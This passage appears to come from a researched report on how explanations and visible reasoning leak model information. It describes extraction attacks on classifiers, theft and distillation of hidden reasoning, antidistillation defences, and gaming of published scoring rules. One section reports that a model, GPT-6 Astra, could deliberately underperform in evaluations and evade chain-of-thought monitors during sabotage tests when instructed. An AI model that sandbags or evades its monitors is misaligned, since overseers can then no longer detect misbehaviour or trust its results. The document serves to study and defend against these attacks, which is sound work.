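LIME places the edges at the quartiles of its background data, so they don't depend on the lender's model, and anyone with similar data can calculate them even if the lender withholds them. In the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped, edges from the attacker's own data worked as well as the service's, and were 0.7 points better on average. For logistic regression on the crop data, one example of each crop was enough to reproduce the gain. The handwritten digits needed more data, as one example of each digit gave a gain of 12.9 points, compared with 18.6 from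 the service's edges.

The researchers then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that requests no explanations. It calculates its own edges and tries inputs unlike those it has already sent. It also takes pairs of inputs that received different answers and repeatedly halves the distance between them to approach the decision boundary. The following figures are averages of the paper's results for each combination.

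| Attack | Features chosen by | Bin edges | Fidelity, data with numerical features | Fidelity, purely categorical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack, no explanation | Chance | None | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS, edges withheld | Service's ranking | None | 63.3% | 82.4% |
| AUTOLYCUS, full explanation | Service's ranking | Service's | 72.7% | 83.6% |
| Basic attack with its own edges | Chance | Attacker's | 73.7% | 82.8% |
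| CUTPURSE | Chance | Attacker's | 79.6% | 81.1% |

When the edges were withheld, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 16.3 points on data with numerical features. About 10 points came from replacing the missing edges and about 6 from CUTPURSE's better search. The gap therefore measures how much a determined attacker can improve, not how much the explanation leaks. Withholding the edges stopped the published version of AUTOLYCUS, but not an attacker who knew how LIME calculates them.

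Magara and colleagues limit their claims to default LIME and SHAP settings on tabular data, and they did not test neural networks. Their attacker also received probabilities, knew what type of model to train and had examples from the same field. When the attacker had examples of only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's bin edges outperformed the attacker's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. CUTPURSE did slightly worse than AUTOLYCUS on purely categorical data, where bin edges have no real meaning.

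The ranking test covers only one use of an attribution, choosing which features to change. Its results don't contradict the invented loan example, in which dividing each exact contribution by its input reveals the model's weights. The lender can therefore publish the order of its reasons with more confidence than their exact contributions.

### Rounding and noise

If the lender rounded contributions to the nearest 0.5, the applicant's −1.20 for credit utilisation would become −1.0, and the outsider would estimate the weight as −1.0 instead of −1.2. But he could choose more extreme inputs. With a credit utilisation of 5.0, the contribution is −6.0. Rounding changes a contribution by at most 0.25, so when he divides by 5.0, his estimate of the weight is off by at most 0.05. Rounding therefore protects the weight only if the lender also rejects implausible applications.

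Random noise has a similar weakness. If the lender adds new noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each reply, averaging 100 replies to the same application reduces the standard deviation to 0.05. The lender could return the same noisy reply whenever it receives the same application, but the outsider could then vary the application slightly to get new noise.

Published measurements of how well noise protects models seem to conflict. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Yan and colleagues slightly perturbed the explanations their attack used to copy image classifiers, the copies' accuracy changed by only 0.49 points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. By contrast, *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering explanations cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%.

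Yan and colleagues measured whether an outsider could copy the model, while Ben Hmida and colleagues measured membership leakage, which is how well an attacker can tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test copying, so a lender worried that a rival will copy its model can't rely on their figures. Yan's results should not discourage a hospital that wants to protect its patients' privacy.

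DeepLeak covers 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. It measures leakage as the share of training images that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. For methods with adjustable settings, the researchers used software to search for settings that reduced leakage. With SHAP and LIME, they varied the size and shape of the image regions that receive a score, and fewer, larger regions generally leaked less. For the five methods without such settings, they capped extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added noise. SHAP's leakage on traffic signs fell from 28.8% to 0.3%. Leakage from Anchors, a method that explains decisions with if-then rules, fell only from 43% to 20% on CIFAR-100.

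The benefit is uncertain because the attack in the study learned from training images and images outside the training set that came from different distributions. When the researchers drew both from the same distribution, the attack identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of the training images across seven methods, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Some of the leakage that DeepLeak removed may therefore have reflected differences between kinds of image rather than information about individual records.

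The reported average loss of at most 3.3% in "utility" is also hard to interpret. Utility here means stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Adding noise to saliency maps of traffic signs made them 88% less sensitive to such changes. This counts as an improvement in utility, so the measure can't show whether a person would still learn anything from the noisy maps.

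A service may also protect one output and leave another exposed. MemGuard, a defence described in the review, disguises a model's confidence scores to hide who was in the training data. Attacks that also used explanations could still tell who was in it, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Differentially private explanations

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee, whereas the methods in DeepLeak are supported only by test results. Training is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's record would barely change the probability of any result. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's influence on the model and adding noise during training. An explanation calculated only from such a model carries the same guarantee. But Oksuz and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers people in the training data.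 It doesn't protect a new applicant whose report leaks, and an outsider can still copy the model. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' comparison, training the classifiers this way also made them between 2.5% and 10% worse.

*Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano, 2024) applies differential privacy only to the explanations. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds noise while training a second network, which generates the counterfactuals. The attacker knows nothing about the training data and sends random inputs. One of the three datasets, Give Me Some Credit, contains 150,000 loan applicants and is used to predict who will run into financial trouble within two years.

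On the credit data, copies built from 50 to 200 queries agreed with the original model on 83% to 87% of cases with ordinary counterfactuals and 60% to 75% with private ones. Across all budgets up to 1,000 queries, agreement was 60% to 83% with private counterfactuals and 57% to 79% with none. Making the counterfactuals private therefore removed most of the extra leakage they caused. This was a side effect, because differential privacy does not guarantee any protection for the decision boundary, and another attack might recover more.

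The counterfactuals also became less useful. On the credit data, an ordinary counterfactual raised the model's probability of the other outcome by 0.24 on average, and a private one raised it by 0.12. The private ones also resembled real applicants no more than the attacker's random inputs did. Ezzeddine and colleagues consider this loss of quality acceptable, but they measured it on random inputs rather than real applications. A lender is more likely to refuse an applicant again if the suggestion she followed moves her probability only half as far.

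### Query limits and access control

A query limit has to account for what each reply contains. On the same credit data, an attacker needed 50 queries to build a copy with 80% agreement when replies included ordinary counterfactuals, and more than 1,000 when they didn't. A limit of 100 would have stopped only the attacker without counterfactuals. One exact counterfactual is enough to copy the loan model's rule, so no limit that still lets people apply can protect that model.

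Query limits do more against attacks that must use some of their queries to explore. With 100 queries, CUTPURSE sometimes did worse than AUTOLYCUS, because it can use up to 15 of them to try unfamiliar inputs and up to 40 to search for the decision boundary. In the examples that Magara and colleagues report, CUTPURSE was ahead at 250 queries. A service can also look for unusual patterns of queries, but Oksuz and colleagues note that an attack with few queries can look like ordinary use and that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. They class the evidence for limits and monitoring as partial or indirect. Checking identities probably matters more than the exact limit, because it makes extra accounts expensive.

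Access control protects stored reports from theft and from curious staff, although none of these works measures how much it helps. It can't stop an applicant from sharing her own report. The lender can reduce the harm by keeping the numbers behind her login and offering a version for sharing that gives the reasons in words.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should still be safe if the enemy captured a description of it. The modern form of his principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This works because a key is short, random and unrelated to the message. If someone steals it, the owner can replace it within seconds with another that works just as well.

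Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that a model which depends on secrecy is badly designed, but it doesn't show that a lender can publish its model safely. The principle relies on a secret key, and the lender's obvious candidate, the decision boundary that a copyist wants, can't serve as one. A good cipher reveals nothing useful about its key in normal use, whereas every loan decision shows which side of the boundary an applicant is on. The lender also can't replace the boundary if someone copies it, because retraining on the same records would produce nearly the same one. The boundary is valuable because it separates people who are likely to repay from people who aren't, so a very different one would usually mean worse decisions.

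The principle is still useful for judging defences. Withholding bin edges protected models only from attackers who didn't calculate the edges themselves, which is the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against. Differential privacy does better because its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole procedure except the random numbers. An organisation should assume that outsiders know its type of model, its explanation method and its defences, and should rely only on secrets it can replace, such as passwords and the random numbers used to generate the noise.

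Some models could remain secure after publication for a different reason. If the lender checks every applicant's income and payment record against independent sources, someone who knows the weights still can't fake a better record. The lender would then mainly lose its advantage over competitors, which is a commercial loss rather than a security failure.

### A test for releasing a layer

Before releasing a layer, an organisation can ask whether it puts at risk the model, the people in the training data or the person whose case the layer explains, since a defence that protects one may not protect another. It should then estimate how much extra information the layer leaks by attacking its own system with and without it. It also needs to test whether the recipient can still find an error or choose a useful next step if the layer is withheld or blurred. Finally, it should check whether an outsider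 could get the same information without the layer.

A fair estimate of an explanation layer's marginal leakage compares it with the best attack that works without it, and this comparison can reverse the decision to withhold the layer. In the CUTPURSE experiments, releasing bin edges raised AUTOLYCUS's fidelity by about 9 points on data with numerical features, but the full explanation gave no advantage over an attacker who calculated his own edges. Withholding the edges would therefore deprive honest readers of information and protect little, unless outsiders have no suitable data.

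The table applies the test to the loan model. It assumes that the lender otherwise says only "approved" or "refused".

| Layer | Asset at risk | What the layer adds for an outsider | What the applicant loses without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two main reasons | Model | The order of two weights | The explanation for her refusal | Release |
| Her recorded inputs | Her personal data | Nothing about the weights | The chance to spot a wrong income | Release to her alone |
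| Exact contributions | Model and her personal data | All four weights from one report | Little, if she has the reasons and inputs | Keep for auditors |
| Exact nearest counterfactual | Model | The whole rule from one reply | A target to aim for | Replace with a rounded target |

The lender can sometimes release a rounded version of a layer instead of withholding it. If the applicant changes only her credit utilisation, her target before rounding is about −0.46. The lender can tell her to aim for −0.5, which would give her a score of 0.05 and an approval. It should always round past the boundary, because a target of −0.4 would leave her with a score of −0.07 and another refusal. The outsider learns only that the boundary is near −0.5 for this applicant, though he could learn more from many such targets.

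The lender also has to test its layers together, because someone who can open one can usually open the others. Neither the contributions nor the inputs alone reveal the weights, but a stolen report containing both reveals all four weights. The test results have no common unit, so the lender must still judge how much leakage to accept for a clearer explanation. If an exact layer fails the test but someone needs to check it, the lender can show it to an auditor or, for some claims, provide a cryptographic proof.

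## Summaries in place of raw reasoning in language models

Companies that sell access to language models also withhold part of an explanation, in this case ordinary text. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It tries different approaches, checks the results and drops any approach that fails, which makes it better at hard problems in mathematics and programming. The steps can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Most companies withhold these steps and instead offer a reasoning summary, which is a shortened account of them.

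A user therefore sees the answer first and can then read a summary of the reasoning, sometimes only on request. The raw reasoning is a further layer that only the developer can read. Programmers receive a copy of it that they cannot read. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, each block of reasoning returned to a customer's software contains the full text in encrypted form, so that the software can send it back when the conversation continues.

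### How companies came to hide raw reasoning

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 models when it released them in September 2024. It gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning text, or chain of thought, for signs that a model is about to misbehave. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users unpolished reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on the reasoning.

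In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and let users read everything R1 wrote before answering. Anthropic also showed raw reasoning at first, in Claude Sonnet 3.7. It switched to summaries with Claude 4 later that year and told the few customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

All three large American developers now hide their models' raw reasoning. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, a Google guide from September 2026, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* from June 2026, which predates its GPT-6 Astra model.

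| Developer | Reasoning text that a programmer gets by default | What she can switch on | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | A summary, on models that support it | Not available |
| Anthropic | None on newer models, a summary on older ones | A summary, or short progress updates between actions | Not available under any setting |
| Google | None | A summary | Not available |

Anthropic says it leaves out even the summary by default so that the answer starts to appear sooner. Some of its newer models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

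Customers still pay for the reasoning they cannot read. In a sample reply in OpenAI's guide, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, or 86%.

OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights it has published. Developers who run these models can read the raw reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises them not to show it to end users. The reasoning might contain harmful material or reveal instructions the developer meant to keep private.

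### Why reasoning text makes good training material

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A rival with a paid account can also distil a company's model. Unlike an outsider who copies a classifier, the rival usually wants to copy a skill, such as solving mathematical problems.

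Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, give an example that shows why reasoning helps a student model learn. For **a** = (1, 2) and **b** = (−3, 2), the problem is to find the number k that makes k**a** + **b** parallel to **a** − 3**b**. A student trained only on the answer, −1/3, learns almost nothing about how to reach it. The full reasoning starts from the fact that parallel vectors are multiples of each other, sets their components in proportion, solves for k and checks the result. It also gives the student more to learn from, because students learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. A bare answer has only a few tokens, while R1's reasoning averaged about 6,100 in this study, much of it about method.

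Zhang and colleagues tested whether hiding the reasoning prevents this kind of training. They trained a model to write plausible reasoning that fits a teacher's visible answers and summaries, then trained student models on the result. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, a student based on Meta's Llama 3.1 solved 52.4% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition questions, compared with 16.4% for a student trained on the answers and summaries alone.

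That gap probably overstates how much the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini. The model that wrote the reasoning had learned from R1, so some of the skill may have come from R1. Training on short answers can also lower performance. It cut another student's MATH500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%. Another comparison avoids part of this problem by using a much weaker model to supply the examples of reasoning. A student trained on the reconstructed text then scored 31.6% on a set of science and mathematics problems, against 19.7% for one trained on the weak model's own reasoning. The student therefore seems to have learned something from GPT-5.4 mini's visible outputs that it could not have learned from the weak model.

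### What companies report about distillation campaigns

R1's success led to allegations in early 2025 that DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of American models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that these allegations resurfaced in 2026 after publications had rebutted them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax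 moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it used, such as internet addresses, account data and reports from industry partners, but did not publish the records. It also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over what separates illicit distillation from standard industry practice. Javaheri and colleagues also cite a September 2026 advisory in which three American agencies, including the FBI, made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

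If Anthropic's figures are right, MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and concentrated on programming and the use of software tools, so hidden reasoning was not the main target. Withholding Claude's reasoning could not have protected its code and tool calls, because customers have to see them.

### Altering the reasoning

A company could instead show reasoning that is harder to learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher chooses each token. Their method favours tokens that the teacher finds likely but that would make a student worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. In its simplest form,

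chance of a token ∝ teacher's probability × e^(λ × harm)

where λ sets the strength of the protection, and harm is the estimated damage to a student that trains on that token. Since the company doesn't know which student a rival will use, it makes the estimate on a stand-in. It shifts the stand-in's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at mathematics. Tokens that become more likely after the shift are the ones that would push a student the same way.

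Suppose the teacher gives probabilities of 55% and 45% to two tokens whose harms are −1 and +1. If λ is 0.5, the probabilities become 31% and 69%. Either token would look natural to a reader, but the teacher now usually picks the one that harms the student.

In one test, the teacher model still answered 70% of questions correctly, while the student models did worse than if they had never trained on its reasoning. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on students only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%.

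The protection did not last when Javaheri and colleagues trained the students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes its correct attempts more likely. They tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. All three made the students worse at first. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings almost caught up with a student that had learned from unaltered reasoning, and they did better than one that had skipped distillation. The strongest setting still held students back, but only because the teacher had become so inaccurate.

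Javaheri and colleagues' explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student model can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes reliable. A student that performs poorly right after distillation may therefore still have learned what its owner needed.

Other researchers rewrite the reasoning after the model has produced it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), this cut student models' accuracy on a general knowledge test to about 10%, close to guessing. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims to keep the information for readers and reports success on several measures, including human judgement. This matters because a teacher model can stay accurate while its reasoning becomes hard to use, as *Conflict-Aware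 Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that continued training the student after distillation, so the results for rewriting may not last either.

### How much a summary protects

Summaries are shorter than the reasoning they replace. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were typically about a quarter of the length of the hidden text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which obtained some of the hidden reasoning, reports that summaries from Claude models were about a fifth of the length. *RECAST* (2026) reports that earlier methods of obtaining hidden reasoning no longer work on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

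Someone copying a language model may not need its hidden reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues gave summaries and answers to a small, weak model, which expanded them into approximate reasoning. A student model trained on this text did worse at first than one trained on the full reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the difference on harder mathematics problems nearly disappeared. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The attack also improved a student with Gemini Flash 3.6 as the teacher, although the researchers had no full reasoning from Gemini for comparison.

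The student models in these tests had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a rival company's models would have, and they trained only on mathematics. If the result holds at a larger scale, raw reasoning gives little advantage over a summary to a copyist who can do more training. A summary may also add little to what the answer alone reveals. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed R1's reasoning, the overlap with the original was 53 out of 100 with a summary and 49 with only the answer. They caution that this measure understates how much a summary helps, but the small difference suggests that withholding summaries would not solve the problem.

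### What users lose

Programmers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning lose a way to find out why it went wrong. Suppose an agent fails to fix a login fault, and its summary mentions only that it checked how sessions expire. The raw reasoning might show that it considered the right cause and dismissed it after misreading a file. A programmer who knew this could point the agent to the correct line, but with only the summary, she has to guess. Google advises developers to study the summaries when a model gives an unexpected answer, which works only if the summary includes the step that failed.

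As a developer who values interpretability, Willison objected to OpenAI's decision in 2024. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained that even the summaries they had requested were often blank. One wanted them for debugging, and another wanted to build users' trust in the product by showing them the steps and sources behind an answer. A third always turned summaries off and doubted that anyone producing large volumes of text could read them.

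That doubt is reasonable for most users, because raw reasoning is much longer than the explanations that failed to help people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Losing access to raw reasoning mainly affects developers investigating a particular failure and outside researchers studying how models behave.

A summary can also mislead. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. If a step in the summary is wrong, the reader cannot tell which model made the mistake. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* compared 33 summaries with the hidden reasoning on competition mathematics problems. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics.

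### Whether the raw text shows how the answer arose

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model computes each token inside its network, and the written steps are outputs of that computation rather than a record of it, so they may be unfaithful. For example, if a prompt contains the answer to a problem, the model could copy it and still write a convincing derivation. Unfaithful text can still be excellent training material. *TraceForge* (2026), a study of how to rebuild hidden reasoning for training, does not claim to recover what the teacher model actually did, partly because reasoning text may be unfaithful.

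In a comparison of summaries with hidden reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it in 9 of 18 pieces of reasoning. It may have remembered the answer, since the problems came from a 2025 competition, or worked it out internally before writing anything. In either case, the derivation was probably not how the model first reached the answer, though it may have served as a check. Eighteen examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the order of the steps can be informative. A summary that rearranged the derivation into a normal proof would remove this clue.

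Raw reasoning is still useful for monitoring if a model has to write down its steps to complete a difficult task, or doesn't control what it writes. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI welcomed this lack of control in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Monitorability, meaning how well someone who reads the text can detect misbehaviour, has therefore fallen. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage tasks.

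OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, so the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-authored by OpenAI researchers described this kind of monitoring as valuable but fragile.

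Forkast, a news site, links the decline to a design in which Astra repeats some of its processing internally and leaves less readable text. OpenAI's overview does not mention this, so the cause is uncertain. Publishing Astra's raw reasoning would not fully explain its behaviour to outsiders, because OpenAI's own monitors already read it and can still miss things.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

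The safety reasons for hiding raw reasoning are valid, but they justify different restrictions. Harmful passages and private instructions are a reason to hide the text from end users, but a weaker reason to hide it from developers, since OpenAI gives developers the raw reasoning of gpt-oss and trusts them to filter it. Research cited by Javaheri and colleagues suggests that summaries also stop models from leaking passwords and access keys they have memorised.

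The argument from monitoring is less direct. A company can publish reasoning text without training the model to make it presentable, so hiding the text helps monitoring only if publishing embarrassing passages would create pressure to do that training. Such pressure is easy to imagine, but the argument also depends on a prediction that the company would give in to it.

Anthropic's main safety argument is that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. The argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but that doesn't make it false. Its strength depends on how much hiding the reasoning slows distillation, and the evidence so far suggests that it makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

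OpenAI shares the reasoning of gpt-oss but withholds that of its leading models. The best explanation is competitive advantage, which OpenAI cited as a reason in 2024, but the pattern doesn't prove this because the leading models may also be more dangerous to copy. A compromise would be to show verified developers raw reasoning for a limited number of requests. OpenAI already requires some organisations to verify their identity before they can receive summaries from its latest models. However, copyists can set up fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic says they have set up thousands.

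Users who need to check an answer can often ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's hidden reasoning. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line and a programmer can run a test, even if the proof or test doesn't reflect how the model found its answer. This evidence is also useful to anyone trying to copy the model, but if a company removed the steps from its model's proofs, they would have little value to mathematicians.

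## When people who know the rules change their behaviour

A loan applicant wants a better decision from the lender, not a copy of its model. If she learns that credit utilisation counted most against her, she can get that decision next time either by gaming the model or by improving her finances.

Suppose an applicant has a card with a £2,000 limit, spends £1,200 on it every month and pays it off on the 5th. The card company reports balances on the 1st, so the lender sees a utilisation of 60%. If she games the model by paying on the 28th instead, the lender sees a figure near zero, although her income and spending haven't changed. Another applicant with the same utilisation has owed £1,200 for years. If he pays off the debt, the lender sees the same fall, but he now has fewer commitments and is probably more likely to repay a new loan. The model treats the two applicants alike because it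 receives the same figures for both.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose pupils. Parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books. Students also study to raise their test scores, but they learn something by doing so.

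Gaming a model takes much less information than copying it. The outsider who copied the loan model needed its weights, or at least their proportions. An applicant who wants to game it only needs to know which input to change and in which direction, and she can learn that from a list of two main reasons. Knowing the exact target would keep her from changing more than she has to, but she doesn't need it. A short, rounded explanation may therefore protect a model from copying and still leave it open to gaming.

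### A model of gaming

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant", an approach now known as strategic classification. The Jury, here the lender, publishes a rule. The Contestant, here the applicant, sees the rule and can change her inputs at a cost that both players know. The lender then applies its rule to the changed inputs. The two players' payoffs are

lender's payoff = share of applicants for whom f(changed inputs) = h(original inputs)

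applicant's payoff = f(changed inputs) − cost of the change

where f is the published rule and h is the correct decision. Since the lender commits to its rule first, it should work out how applicants would respond to each possible rule and publish the one that gives the most correct decisions after they respond. The model judges every decision against the original inputs, so it treats all changes as gaming, including the repayment of a real debt.

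In the original version, approval counts as +1 and refusal as −1, so an applicant gains 2 by turning a refusal into an approval. For the loan example, suppose she gains only 1, and that lowering her credit utilisation costs 2 per unit (one standard deviation). She will then lower it by up to 0.5 units, which adds up to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 points to her score. Applicants who scored between −0.6 and 0 can now pass, although the lender meant to refuse them. The applicant who scored −1.75 won't try, because she would have to lower her utilisation by 1.46 units at a cost of 2.92.

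The lender can respond by raising its threshold from 0 to 0.6. The table shows what happens to four applicants, depending on whether they can lower their reported utilisation.

| Original score | Correct decision | Threshold 0, can move | Threshold 0, can't move | Threshold 0.6, can move | Threshold 0.6, can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | Refuse | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
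| −0.3 | Refuse | Approved, at a cost of 0.5 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 0.3 | Approve | Approved | Approved | Approved, at a cost of 0.5 | Refused |
| 0.8 | Approve | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The higher threshold stops the gaming, but it also refuses people who scored between 0 and 0.6 and did not or could not raise their scores. One of them might owe nothing on her cards, which puts her utilisation at −1.0. With an income of −0.5, late payments of 0.5 and an average history, she scores 0.3. The lender refuses her because she has no card balance to hide and so cannot raise her score that way.

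Whether raising the threshold is worthwhile depends on how many applicants raise their scores. Suppose 100 applicants score between −0.6 and 0, and another 100 between 0 and 0.6. If 70 in each group raise their scores, the old threshold wrongly approves 70 people and the new one wrongly refuses 30. If only 30 in each group do so, the old threshold leads to 30 mistakes and the new one to 70. The higher threshold also makes good applicants work to get loans they already deserved. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a firm might accept this waste when a body concerned with everyone's welfare would not.

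The lender could instead give credit utilisation less weight. With a weight of 0.6, moving half a unit would add only 0.3 points, but the model would make less use of an input informative about people who don't game it.

Finding the best compromise can be difficult. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases in which the cost of a change is the value of someone's new position minus the value of the old one, as with buying books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to finding rules that are only locally best, which no small adjustment would improve. These are worst-case results, so a lender with four inputs can probably find a good rule by trial and error on a computer.

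Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based the cost of changing a message on the revenue the spammer would lose. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of sending the message. Their rule outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But the researchers modelled the spammers' responses, so the test doesn't show how real people would behave.

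### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested published rules on people who could earn money by gaming them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Lenders in Kenya use similar apps to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income. Sending fewer texts does not raise a person's income, so the researchers could treat any change in phone use made to earn a reward as gaming.

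In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen activity, such as making calls, and the researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each activity was to change. A given reward affected the number of texts sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours. Averages over many calls or texts were harder to change than simple counts. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

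The researchers then built two kinds of rule, each using at most three activities. The standard rule assumed that behaviour would stay the same. The robust rule took into account how people would respond, using the estimated costs. The model assumes that each further change costs more than the last, so a person stops where

change in an activity = reward per action ÷ cost of changing it

The standard rule for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. Given an estimated cost of 0.035 for changing this behaviour, a person with ordinary ability to game the rule should send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which should lead to about three fewer. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate. The two rules rewarded outgoing calls about equally, because calls cost much more to change than texts.

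In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they had a characteristic such as a high income. Some learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the rule in plain language, such as a deduction of 1 shilling for every 10 texts, and had a calculator with sliders for trying out different behaviour. The table shows the typical error in the payments across all the characteristics the app predicted.

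| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

Björkegren and colleagues put the loss from disclosing the robust rule at 9.3%, because they compare it with the standard rule kept secret, which is what an institution would be giving up. By that measure, switching to robust rules removed 59% of the loss from transparency, but the standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The robust rule did no worse than the standard one when both were secret, so an institution that plans to keep its rule secret could still use a robust one in case it leaks.

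Participants who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. When the app rewarded them for acting like high earners, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes were not statistically significant. Across all the rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when the rule was secret, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. The experiment doesn't show whether participants needed the exact figures, because no group was told only that calls counted in their favour and texts against them, which is closer to what a refusal letter tells an applicant.

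These effects may be larger or smaller at a bank. The rewards were small and each rule lasted a week, so people had less reason and less time to game the rules than loan applicants do. But phone records are unusually easy to change, they predicted income only weakly, and no one checked whether a text was genuine. A lender that uses verified payment records might lose less from disclosure, even over a longer period.

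Few lenders could repeat the experiment to measure costs, so Björkegren and colleagues tested a cheaper method in the 2026 appendix to the paper. They asked people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards and built robust rules from the answers. In a simulation where the income rules were disclosed, the survey-based rule had a predicted error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for the rule based on measured costs and $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, the survey-based rule was no better than the standard rule. The surveys may help, but these results are predictions from the researchers' own model, not measurements of how people responded to the rules.

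### How much secrecy protects

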